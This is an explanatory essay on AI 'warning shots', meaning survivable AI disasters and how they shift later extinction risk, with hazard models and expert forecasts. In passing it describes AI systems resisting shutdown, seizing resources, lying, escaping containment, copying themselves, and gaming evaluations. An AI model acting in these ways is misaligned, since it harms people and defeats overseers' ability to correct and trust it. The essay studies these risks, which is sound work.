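# Survivable AI catastrophes as warning shots: how a smaller disaster changes the later risk of extinction

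## What is a warning shot, and what do two-outcome models of AI risk leave out?

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an event short of human extinction that gives visible evidence of danger from AI. It might be a disaster that kills thousands of people, or a laboratory catching one of its systems trying to copy itself to an outside server. Many researchers worry that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, most often through misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The survivors of a smaller disaster could learn from it, and their response might make later extinction more or less likely.

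A partial catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster that does serious harm but that humanity survives. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Either can be a warning shot, but a partial catastrophe isn't always one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical AI that runs intensive-care machines and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. Thousands die, and one hospital blames a power cut while another blames a bad firmware update. For most of the investigation, nobody outside it sees any evidence about AI, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on.

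In statistics, a hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. The extinction hazard is that rate for human extinction. Suppose a bicycle parked outside a railway station has a 1 percent chance of being stolen each month. The probability that it is still there after twelve months is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886, so the risk of theft over the year is about 11 percent. The risk is less than 12 percent because a bicycle that has already been stolen cannot be stolen again in a later month. Over ten years, the same monthly rate gives a risk of about 70 percent. The rate can also change over time. If the owner finds scratches on the lock and buys a better one, the hazard falls for every month that follows, but it stays the same if the owner does nothing.

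### Fast growth or extinction

Some economists who study AI risk use models in which AI either makes everyone much richer or kills everyone. Charles Jones of Stanford built a particularly clear one in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) to study when a society should continue with AI and when it should stop.

In the simpler of the two versions in Jones's 2023 working paper, society runs advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). An extinction hazard δ applies for as long as the AI runs, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Expected welfare is then

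EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the population, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and u is the utility that a person gets from a year's consumption. Being dead has a utility of zero. Running the AI for longer pays until the added risk outweighs the added growth, which happens where

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for the United States today, based on a year of life worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption of around $40,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

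If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year at an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, the ratio g/δ is 10, so society should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to people. With logarithmic utility, where it loses value slowly, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a utility function that has an upper limit (Jones's case of γ = 2), the best choice is 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 percent and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones calls the two hazard rates "completely made up", but they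 show how strongly the answer depends on the hazard.

The richer version treats AI adoption as a single gamble in which every human dies with probability δ, and otherwise people get fast growth and perhaps longer lives. At γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for growth of 10 percent a year, and up to 29 percent if AI also halves the ordinary death rate.

Neither version contains a disaster that people survive. That omits two things, and they differ in how easily a modeler could put them back.

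One is the direct harm, the deaths and destruction themselves, which would be fairly simple to add. The people in Jones's model care about their own chance of dying, so, as Jones points out, the model treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. A disaster that killed one person in twenty would count the same as a 5 percent chance of extinction, and it could be included in the ordinary death rate. Jones adds that many people feel the two risks should count differently, which might justify more caution about extinction.

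The simple version also leaves out how a disaster affects later behavior, because society chooses T once and all the growth and risk arrive immediately. Nobody can look at what has happened and choose again, and no event can change the hazard, δ. Yet changing it could matter a great deal. Suppose (the numbers are invented, as Jones's are) that a disaster struck ten years into the forty and people's reaction cut the hazard from 1 percent a year to half a percent. The chance of extinction over the remaining thirty years would fall from about 26 percent to about 14 percent. If their reaction doubled the hazard instead, the chance would rise to about 45 percent. Either shift is bigger than the direct toll, on Jones's accounting, of a disaster that kills one person in twenty.

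Jones did not set out to model any of this, and the paper names other omissions, such as spending on safety and waiting until the risk is lower. The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) list a follow-up paper on the first of these, which asks how much to spend to reduce AI's existential risk.

There is also a case for leaving out disasters short of extinction, because a hostile superintelligence might leave few survivors. *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that such disasters are much more likely than extinction for pandemics, nuclear war and nearly every other global risk, with advanced AI a possible exception. The post quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reasoned that some people could survive a nuclear war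 or an engineered plague in bunkers, but a superintelligent machine could search for them. This reasoning has little bearing on weaker systems or on people who use AI as a weapon, and GiveWell thought deliberate misuse was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a misaligned machine.

### Where the phrase comes from

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer for newcomers, traces the term's first use in AI safety to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that hands more and more work to AI systems, some of which behave well only because good behavior wins them influence. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to prevent its own shutdown. People understand the danger in a general way, but they cannot tell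 exactly how large it is, and fixing it would be expensive, so they may not manage a response until they have "a clear warning shot". Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized failure to serve as a warning.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "warning shots" for cases in which people notice and correct a fairly weak AI system that is seeking power in unintended ways, for instance by lying to humans, breaking out of a contained environment or getting unauthorized access to resources. Such cases are evidence about how well the methods that produced the system work, and Carlsmith thought they were more useful the earlier they came. A warning shot in this sense doesn't guarantee a reaction, and he gave reasons to expect an inadequate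 one. People can recognize a problem without solving it, and some developers will carry on for profit or advantage even when they know the risk. He compared this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

A blunter phrase for a similar idea is "Chernobyl moment", after the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine. In early 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety.

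People use the term "warning shot" in two ways. Carlsmith defines it by what an event reveals, while others define it by what the event makes people do. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, counted an event only if it changed the minds of more than half of the governments, researchers and other relevant people who had been dismissing existential risk from AI. The example was a system about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. Replies pointed out problems with this definition. One noted that a really well-written book could meet it. Another thought it set a very high bar, since COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics.

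The EA Forum topic page *Warning shot* defines a warning shot by its effect, as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. The page distinguishes this from a "warning sign", which raises concern whether or not it is a catastrophe, and a "fire alarm", which makes it common knowledge that a technology threatens extinction. According to the page, writers use the three terms interchangeably.

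Defining a warning shot by its effect settles in advance whether warning shots lower the risk of extinction. If the term covers only events that lower that risk, a disaster that made governments more reckless doesn't count as one. The writer Gwern, in a comment that a reader quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, complained that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who refuse to worry until they see one are therefore waiting for whatever will convince them.

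Gwern's complaint also applies in part to the evidential definition, since one person may see a warning where another sees an easily patched bug. But an event is evidence of danger if it is more likely to happen when AI is dangerous than when AI is safe, regardless of who is persuaded. From here on, "warning shot" means visible evidence of danger, whatever people do about it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post from early 2026, uses the term similarly, for "a non-existential public display of misalignment", and a later commenter applied it to that year's security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, from mid-2026, also distinguishes whether a warning shot occurs from whether it succeeds, that is, leads to effective action.

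### How one disaster could change the risk of the next

The most familiar hope is that a warning shot would lead to regulation. Governments find it hard to act on an abstract technical danger that sounds improbable. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that after an incident, safety advocates can ask officials to respond to a failure that has already happened, and that measures that looked politically impossible, such as mandatory oversight or limits on deployment, become open for discussion. Some people in the industry have said that their own position depends on this sort of evidence. The post quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that much more significant action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

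Development might also slow down without any new law. A company can quickly decide to recall a product, as Carlsmith notes, and a frightened public may turn against further AI development. Slower progress in capabilities would give safety researchers longer to work on each generation of systems before a more dangerous one arrives.

Accidents also show engineers in detail how real systems fail. Another commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* thought this was their main value, and that talk of political will misses it. Everyone already wants aircraft to be safe, for example, and American air-crash investigators add knowledge of how a particular one failed. An AI accident could similarly reveal a misalignment that no test had caught and let developers correct it in later systems. But they might correct only the symptom. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose trainers penalize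 it for lying, and which learns only to avoid the lies they would detect, leaving the hazard as high as before and removing the evidence of it.

The same event can raise the hazard through the normalization of risk, in which people come to accept a danger because earlier incidents did not end badly enough. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were empty, so people found them funny and made memes of them, and Microsoft kept patching the chatbot.

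A warning shot may also lead rivals to speed up, because an event that shows how dangerous AI is will often show how powerful it is too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that military leaders who see AI win battles will want more of it, and that an AI-enabled cyberattack will become an argument for AI-enabled defense. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion using a mathematical model of a race between two developers. If a catastrophe would ruin both developers no matter who caused it, each faces the same loss from it whether it goes first or waits. A disaster that makes the danger look worse therefore gives neither of them a reason to hold back. This result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

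Finally, a disaster can damage the institutions that would have to deal with the next one. GiveWell considered events that kill hundreds of millions of people. It judged full recovery considerably more likely than not, but warned that such an event could degrade the institutions behind scientific and social progress, or upset a fairly favorable balance between countries, and so leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. With AI, a smaller disaster might be enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a severe pandemic that ties up governments while AI development continues at close to its old pace. That would raise the extinction hazard even if every official involved understood exactly what caused the pandemic.

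## How does a partial catastrophe change the chance of extinction in a sequential model?

New regulation, complacency, racing and weakened governments all change the extinction hazard in the years after a disaster. A sequential risk model, in which events happen in order and each can change the hazards that follow, shows how much those changes matter. The simplest version has three rates. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published paper.

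### One hazard before the disaster, another after it

Suppose the world starts in a normal state, with an extinction hazard of a per year and a partial-catastrophe hazard of m per year. If a partial catastrophe happens, the extinction hazard changes permanently from a to b. Further partial catastrophes have no effect in this version of the model. If people respond cautiously, b is smaller than a; if they respond recklessly, b is larger; and if they carry on as before, b equals a.

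Humanity can reach year T either without a partial catastrophe or with one along the way.

To survive T years without a partial catastrophe, the world has to avoid both kinds of event. In a very short time dt, the chance of extinction is a·dt and the chance of a partial catastrophe is m·dt, so the chance of neither is 1 − (a+m)dt. Multiplying this over all the short intervals up to year T gives the chance of avoiding both for the whole period, e^(−(a+m)T).

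With one, the partial catastrophe strikes at some date s. The world has to get as far as s with neither event, which has probability e^(−(a+m)s). The partial catastrophe then has to strike in the next instant, ds, which has probability m·ds. After that, humanity has to survive the remaining T − s years at the new hazard, which has probability e^(−b(T−s)). Since s could be any date between now and year T, an integral adds up the product of these probabilities over all of them. The chance of surviving to year T is therefore

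S(T) = e^(−(a+m)T) + ∫₀ᵀ m e^(−(a+m)s) e^(−b(T−s)) ds

and the integral works out (unless b happens to equal a + m) to give

S(T) = e^(−(a+m)T) + [m/(a+m−b)] · (e^(−bT) − e^(−(a+m)T))

Extinction risk is 1 − S(T). As a check, setting b equal to a reduces S(T) to e^(−aT), the chance of survival in a world without partial catastrophes. This is the correct result when partial catastrophes don't change the extinction risk.

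Models of this family are common outside AI. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) gives the general mathematics for things like cars and cancers, where failure often takes several steps and can happen in more than one way. It also sketches an application to "cascading disasters", in which each disaster can substantially change the risk of later ones. *Optimal dividends for a NatCat insurer* (2025) includes a switch much like the one from a to b. The insurer covers natural catastrophes whose frequency jumps from time to time, and a climate tipping point raises the arrival rate of those jumps from 1/3 to 1/2. But the insurer can only choose what dividends to pay and cannot influence the switch, whereas people's reaction to an AI disaster would largely determine b.

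### Thirty years with invented numbers

Let a be 0.02, m be 0.05 and T be 30 years. If a partial catastrophe changes nothing, the risk of extinction over the period is 45.1 percent. If it halves the extinction hazard to 0.01, the risk is 36.2 percent, and if it raises the hazard to 0.03, the risk is 52.2 percent. The table splits each total by whether a partial catastrophe came before the extinction. (Rounding means that the rows don't always add up exactly.)

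| Extinction hazard after a partial catastrophe (b) | Extinction with no partial catastrophe first | Extinction after a partial catastrophe | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1% | 0% | 25.1% |
| 0.01 | 25.1% | 11.2% | 36.2% |
| 0.02 | 25.1% | 20.0% | 45.1% |
| 0.03 | 25.1% | 27.2% | 52.2% |

The 25.1 percent is the same in every row because it is the chance that extinction happens without a partial catastrophe first, so no response to a partial catastrophe can reduce it. Even if survivors made AI perfectly safe afterward, the total chance of extinction would still be 25.1 percent.

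*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause permanent disaster, splits existential risk in the same way, into the probability of an existential outcome together with a civilization-scale catastrophe and the probability of an existential outcome without one, for instance through a gradual and permanent loss of human control. The paper adds that calling an outcome "catastrophe-mediated" requires explaining how the catastrophe contributed to it. The third row of the table shows why, since extinction follows a partial catastrophe in 20 percent of futures but the catastrophe contributes to none of those extinctions.

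The formula also implies that when b is 0.01, doubling the rate of partial catastrophes to 0.10 a year lowers extinction risk from 36.2 to 32.4 percent, because the safer state tends to arrive sooner. This comparison leaves out the people killed in the extra disasters, and how to weigh their deaths is a separate question about value.

### How long the response lasts

So far the model has made the generous assumption that the response is permanent. The effect of this assumption is easiest to see if the partial catastrophe happens today, because then only the response can vary. The extinction risk then depends on the sum of the yearly hazards. With no response, the sum is 30 × 0.02 = 0.60, and the risk is 1 − e^(−0.60), the same 45.1 percent as before.

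If the disaster halves the hazard for five years and everyone then returns to their old habits, the total hazard falls to 0.55 and the risk of extinction to 42.3 percent. If the halving lasts for all thirty years, the total is 0.30 and the risk is 25.9 percent. The five-year response lowers the risk by less than 3 percentage points, and the lasting one lowers it by about 19.

A much stronger response doesn't make up for lasting only a short time. If fear reduced the hazard to zero for five years and it then returned to 0.02, the risk would still be 39.3 percent. Permanently cutting the hazard by just one sixth would result in the same risk.

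The effect of five years of caution therefore depends on whether it produces lasting changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so it leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds some state hazard. A complete pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous.

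What a laboratory learns from safety research this month also protects it from every later model. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard about every 2.9 months, although Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive such research is. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of control, so the model doesn't include a disaster that people could learn from. Still, the difference between delay and safety research suggests that a scare will mostly postpone the danger if it leads only to delay, but could lower b for good if it leads to five years of successful safety research.

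*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever they do, so a warning cannot speed it up. The hazard of a disaster that hits both firms grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. A warning could lower that hazard only by persuading the firms to hold back, and the effect would last only as long as they did.

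A disaster can make the next one less likely even if nobody responds to it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to an unauthorized task, such as passing evaluations without doing the underlying work. Diverting more capacity raises the chance of a "common loss" that destroys part of the economy's output.

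In Pinter's example, a common loss cuts income by 20 percent. People save less, so the stock of AI capacity is 20 percent smaller in the next period. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and therefore more valuable, so the agents have a stronger reason to do it and divert less. The chance of another common loss falls from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. If no more losses occur, saving rebuilds the stock of AI capacity, and the risk rises again.

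Among economic models of AI, this one comes close to having a partial catastrophe that changes the next hazard. But it does not include extinction. The improvement is also temporary by construction, because it comes from people being poorer and not from anything they have learned. The size of the drop depends partly on a simplifying assumption that all AI capacity wears out every period. With longer-lasting equipment, one bad year would reduce that capacity by less.

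### When nobody knows which response will follow

People waiting for a warning shot don't get to choose b. Suppose a partial catastrophe today has a probability p of producing a cautious response, which halves the extinction hazard to 0.01 for the whole thirty years. Otherwise it produces a reckless one, which raises the hazard to 0.03. The chance of survival is 74.1 percent after the cautious response, 40.7 percent after the reckless one and 54.9 percent if the event never happens. The event therefore lowers the risk of extinction only if

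0.741p + 0.407(1 − p) > 0.549

which means that p has to be above about 43 percent.

The threshold is below 50 percent, even though the hazard moves by the same amount in either direction, because each extra bit of hazard does less harm when the hazard is already high, since some of the people it would have killed would have died anyway. Caution adds about 19 percentage points to the chance of survival, while recklessness removes about 14. If the hazard can go up or down by the same amount d, the threshold is 1/(1 + e^(dT)). With these numbers, the threshold is 47.5 percent over ten years and about 27 percent over a century.

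The threshold shifts a lot when the two responses are less symmetrical, so this result offers little reassurance. If the reckless response doubles the hazard to 0.04, the probability of caution must be more than 56 percent. If the reckless hazard is 0.03, as before, but caution wears off after five years while recklessness lasts for all thirty, the threshold is about 83 percent.

Recklessness might well be the longer-lasting of the two. Tan finds that a warning shot speeds up a race when each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Developers could easily keep believing this after a disaster, especially if someone else's system caused it.

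### Disasters of different sizes

Giving every partial catastrophe the same b is crude, because a disaster that kills fifty people will probably not get the same reaction as one that kills fifty thousand. Tan expects a warning shot to work only if it is severe enough for regulators or developers to change the rewards of racing, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. This implies a threshold of severity below which b equals a or is slightly higher, and above which b falls.

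If partial catastrophes reduce the extinction hazard only above a threshold size, most of the benefit can disappear. Suppose that one in five halves the hazard and the rest are too small to change anything. The hazard of a partial catastrophe large enough to matter is then 0.01 a year instead of 0.05, and the 30-year extinction risk is 42.6 percent, compared with 36.2 percent when every partial catastrophe halves the hazard.

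A very large disaster, by contrast, might leave too few functioning institutions to respond. The most useful warning could therefore be a medium-sized disaster, big enough to force a change but small enough that governments can still carry it out. No one knows where that range lies for AI, or whether it exists.

The size of a disaster may also take time to become clear. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) models a climate catastrophe whose chance of starting at any given time depends on temperature. Once it starts, the damage grows through five stages toward one of three final levels. Policymakers in the model learn the final level as soon as the process starts, but governments might not if an AI disaster spread over months, such as a slow corruption of financial records. They might then choose a response suited to a much smaller event while most of the harm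 was still to come.

### More than one disaster

In the simplest model, only the first partial catastrophe changes the extinction hazard. Suppose instead that every one halves it, from 0.02 to 0.01 to 0.005 and so on, and that they keep arriving at a rate of 0.05 a year. The 30-year risk is then 33.8 percent, only slightly lower than the 36.2 percent from a single halving, because later disasters have fewer years left to reduce the risk and act on a hazard that is already small. If each one instead raises the hazard by 50 percent, the risk is 57.0 percent, up from 52.2 percent when only the first one counts. Repeated disasters therefore change the risk more when people respond badly to them (4.8 percentage points) than when they respond well (2.4 points).

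Concern can also fade gradually between disasters without people forgetting them. *Mitigating Disaster Risks in the Age of Climate Change* (Hong, Wang and Yang, 2020) models people who know that weather disasters arrive at either a low or a high rate, but not which. They consider the high rate more likely after each disaster and less likely after each quiet stretch. How much they should spend on protection depends on how likely they currently think the high rate is.

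Suppose disasters arrive at a yearly rate of either 0.05 or 0.15, which means once every twenty years on average or about once every seven. Suppose also that people update their beliefs rationally and start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of the higher rate. A disaster is three times as likely under the higher rate, so when one happens, it triples the odds of that rate and raises their estimate to 43 percent. Each year without another disaster then lowers the estimate, and after eleven such years it is back to 20 percent.

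A five-year burst of concern about AI could partly reflect this kind of learning, although quiet years are much less reassuring if the systems are steadily becoming more dangerous. The protective spending in the weather model also differs. Sandbags and early-warning systems reduce the damage from each disaster without changing the arrival rate, but only a lower arrival rate helps against extinction.

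Data on real disasters show both the clustering and the learning. *The Return to Adaptation in a Changing Climate* (Hong, Ng and Xu, 2025) covers tropical cyclones in 109 countries from 1980 to 2019. In an average year, a country had about a 13 percent chance of at least one landfall. Over the three years after a year with a landfall, the yearly chance was 3.6 percentage points higher. Yet cyclones did less economic damage when they came in clusters. Hong, Ng and Xu attribute this to countries preparing for more cyclones. They estimate that without such preparation, average income in cyclone-exposed countries would have been 6.5 percent lower in 2019.

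A first disaster can therefore come before a more dangerous period and still leave people better protected during it. But one cyclone is very unlikely to cause another three years later, so the higher rate afterwards most likely reflects a risk that already existed when the first storm hit. In the simple model, by contrast, a and b describe a change that the disaster itself causes.

### A disaster that weakens the response

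A disaster may make people more cautious but less able to act on that caution. Suppose the caution halves the extinction hazard and damage to institutions multiplies it by 1.5. Then b = 0.02 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.015, and the 30-year risk is 40.9 percent, so the partial catastrophe still lowers the risk on balance.

But the two effects may not last equally long. If the disaster strikes today, the caution wears off after five years and the damage lasts for all thirty, then the extinction hazard is 0.015 for the first five years and 0.03 for the other twenty-five. The total risk is 56.2 percent, compared with 45.1 percent without the disaster. The disaster lowers the hazard during the first five years, so anyone who looked only at that period would wrongly conclude that it had reduced the total risk.

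Cooperation can weaken even when every institution survives. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) simulates twelve world regions that can join or leave a coalition to limit emissions. In the main simulation, a climate tipping point becomes possible at 2°C of warming, around 2046, and strikes in 2060, doubling the damage from warming. India leaves the coalition when tipping becomes possible, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after it happens. Regions that leave emit more than they did as members.

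The reason is free-riding. As the world warms, the gap between what members and outsiders emit widens, so membership requires a bigger sacrifice, while outsiders still benefit from the members' restraint. Cai and colleagues prove only for a simplified case with identical regions that the gap widens. In the simulation, the coalition shrinks after the tipping point, but different numbers might change that result.

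They also set up a version with two tipping points, in which the hazard of the worse one is zero until the milder one has happened. In the notation used here, a is zero and b is positive. AI risk is unlikely to follow this pattern, because a misaligned system might cause extinction without first causing a smaller disaster.

### How hard to try after the first disaster

The calculations above take the response as given. Some climate economists have calculated the best response, which is often to try less hard than before.

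In *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, Cai, Lenton and Lontzek model five climate tipping points, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation. The likelihood of each depends on which of the others have already happened. The model uses the social cost of carbon, the cost of the future damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, to measure how much effort to put into cutting emissions. Passing a tipping point usually lowers this cost because cutting emissions can no longer prevent that loss.

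Greenland's melting is the main exception because it makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the most damaging of the five events, much more likely. The social cost of carbon therefore jumps, and the best policy is to end carbon dioxide emissions before 2040. The order of the two events matters, because if the Atlantic circulation collapses first, the social cost of carbon instead follows its lowest path, though it stays above $110 a ton.

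By this reasoning, a partial AI catastrophe justifies extra effort against extinction if it raises the extinction hazard or shows that the hazard was higher than people had thought. The number of people it has already killed is not in itself a reason. Governments may well react to the death toll anyway, which is one way a real b could differ from the best available one. Unlike meltwater from Greenland, which acts on the Atlantic directly, an AI disaster would change the extinction hazard mainly through what people did next.

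In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) estimate the cost of ignoring the first disaster. Their model has three tipping points and lets the policymaker choose a new policy after each, so they had to solve eight linked problems, one for each combination of tipping points that might already have occurred. Following a fairly relaxed climate policy until the first tipping point, then switching to the best policy available, costs $2.7 trillion more than following the best policy from the start. Switching only after the second tipping point raises that cost to $3.9 trillion.

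In this model, a late response to the first event is therefore worth $1.2 trillion, but even a prompt response does not recover the $2.7 trillion lost by waiting for a disaster. Both figures assume that the policymaker notices each tipping point when it happens and understands what has changed.

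## Does a partial catastrophe mean that extinction is more likely, or less?

A partial catastrophe can change the extinction hazard, as in the two-hazard model, but it can also show that the hazard was already high. The causal effect of a warning is how much the event changes later extinction risk, mainly through people's responses. The evidential effect is how much the event should change our estimate of the risk that already existed.

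These effects can work in opposite directions. People who take blood-pressure medicine have more strokes than people who have never needed it, even though the medicine prevents strokes, because needing it is a sign of high blood pressure. Similarly, even if every AI disaster made people safer, extinction could be more likely after a disaster than after a decade without one, because a disaster is a sign that the risk is high.

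### A warning that halves the risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and nobody knows which it is. A warning occurs with 60 percent probability in the dangerous world and 20 percent in the safe one, where AI systems still sometimes fail in alarming ways. If nobody responds, the risk of extinction is 30 percent in the dangerous world and 2 percent in the safe one. A warning always triggers a response that halves the risk.

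Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the world is dangerous once a warning has come:

P(dangerous | warning) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Without a response, the extinction risk would then be 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 2 = 23 percent. The response halves it to 11.5 percent.

If no warning comes, the chance that the world is dangerous falls to one third, and the extinction risk is 11.3 percent. That is almost the same as the 11.5 percent risk after a warning, even though the warning cut that risk from 23 percent. Someone who compared futures with and without a warning might therefore wrongly conclude that warnings make no difference. Averaged over all futures, the risk is 11.4 percent, and it would be 16 percent if people ignored warnings.

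The ratio of extinction risk between the two groups is the product of an evidential factor and a causal one. In this example, the evidence from a warning roughly doubles the estimated risk (23 percent against 11.3) and the response halves it, so the two almost cancel out. If the response removed only a quarter of the risk, extinction would be about one and a half times as likely after a warning as without one (17.3 percent against 11.3), even though the response had lowered the risk. The response has to remove slightly more than half the risk for extinction to be less likely after a warning than without one.

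A conditional forecast, such as the probability of extinction if a particular disaster happens, reflects both the evidence from the disaster and the response to it. If a forecaster thinks a disaster would double the risk, the evidence might quadruple it while the response halves it. Or the evidence might raise it by a third while a reckless response raises it by another half. The forecast is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the disaster would be helpful or harmful. To isolate the causal effect, a forecaster would have to compare the risk after the same event with and without the response, which in the example means comparing 11.5 percent with 23 percent.

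### Three disasters in *Conditional Trees*

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate short-term predictions. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a revised probability on each branch.

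The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers to help choose a shorter list for a slower survey, at about twenty minutes a question. Eleven experts also took the slower survey, but each saw only a random selection, so just 4 to 6 experts answered any one question. The experts' average estimate of extinction by 2100 was 17 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.25 percent. (Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.)

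Three of the questions describe warning shots.

An "administrative disempowerment warning shot" happens if, by 2030, AI systems shut many people in some country out of ordinary life, even if nobody dies. Examples include freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for a year, or preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts gave this a 37 percent chance and thought it would make extinction 1.9 times as likely as they currently estimate, raising the probability from 17 percent to about 32 percent. They thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if such an event happens than if it doesn't.

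A "power-seeking behavior warning shot" happens if, by 2050, an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop does something like hacking, copying itself or taking control of a bank account on its own initiative, and developers then try to disable or destroy it. Such an event could easily be a near miss. The experts gave it a 54 percent chance. Their estimate of extinction would rise to about 24 percent if it happened and fall to about 10 percent if it didn't.

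In the deadliest of the three scenarios, AI systems kill more than a million people within a single year by 2050, without the people in charge intending it. The scenario also requires a panel of experts to judge, within two years, that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10 percent. Only superforecasters answered this question. They gave the scenario a 6 percent chance and thought on average that it would make extinction 23 times as likely.

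The million-deaths question comes closest to isolating the evidential effect, because the response fails in its scenario. But a failed response is itself evidence that governments handle AI disasters badly. A companion question with the same death toll and a successful response would have been valuable, because comparing the answers would give some indication of how much the response matters. The difference would still not be purely causal, because a successful response would be evidence that governments are competent.

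One or two people account for much of these averages. The superforecasters' average for administrative disempowerment was a 13-fold increase, but one of the eight raised their estimate from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, a hundredfold increase. The other seven averaged no change, and one of them lowered their estimate. A single strong opinion also dominated the average for the million-deaths question. Among the five experts who answered the administrative question, one expected the risk to triple.

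The team's process for producing questions also favored bad news, because interviewers usually asked for events that would raise the risk. They switched to reassuring events mainly when someone's estimate was already very high. The expert who suggested administrative disempowerment had imagined a response of "security theater" instead of a real fix, but the final question left the response open. Another expert suggested a major AI disaster that leads to very strong coordination between the United States, China, Israel and others. The question writers dropped the disaster and asked only whether an intergovernmental organization for AI safety would exist. As a result, none of the questions in the slower survey described a disaster followed by a good response.

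McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. So the experts' answers don't show that they expected a warning shot to cause extinction, or even to do more harm than good.

### A deadlier warning and a lower estimate

A separate project at the institute, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, produced a result that seems to point the other way. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people, half concerned about AI and half skeptical, debated online and in video calls. They looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about the likelihood of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 25 percent in the concerned group and 0.1 percent among the skeptics.

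One of the events was "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people on two separate occasions by 2030. The participants considered it twice, once for about ten minutes and once for about an hour. The table gives each group's median answers. The researchers calculated the last column from the participants' other answers.

| Version and group | Chance of escalating warning shots | Existential catastrophe if they happen | Existential catastrophe if they don't |
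|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, concerned | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
| One hour, skeptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Ten minutes, concerned | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| Ten minutes, skeptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.1% |

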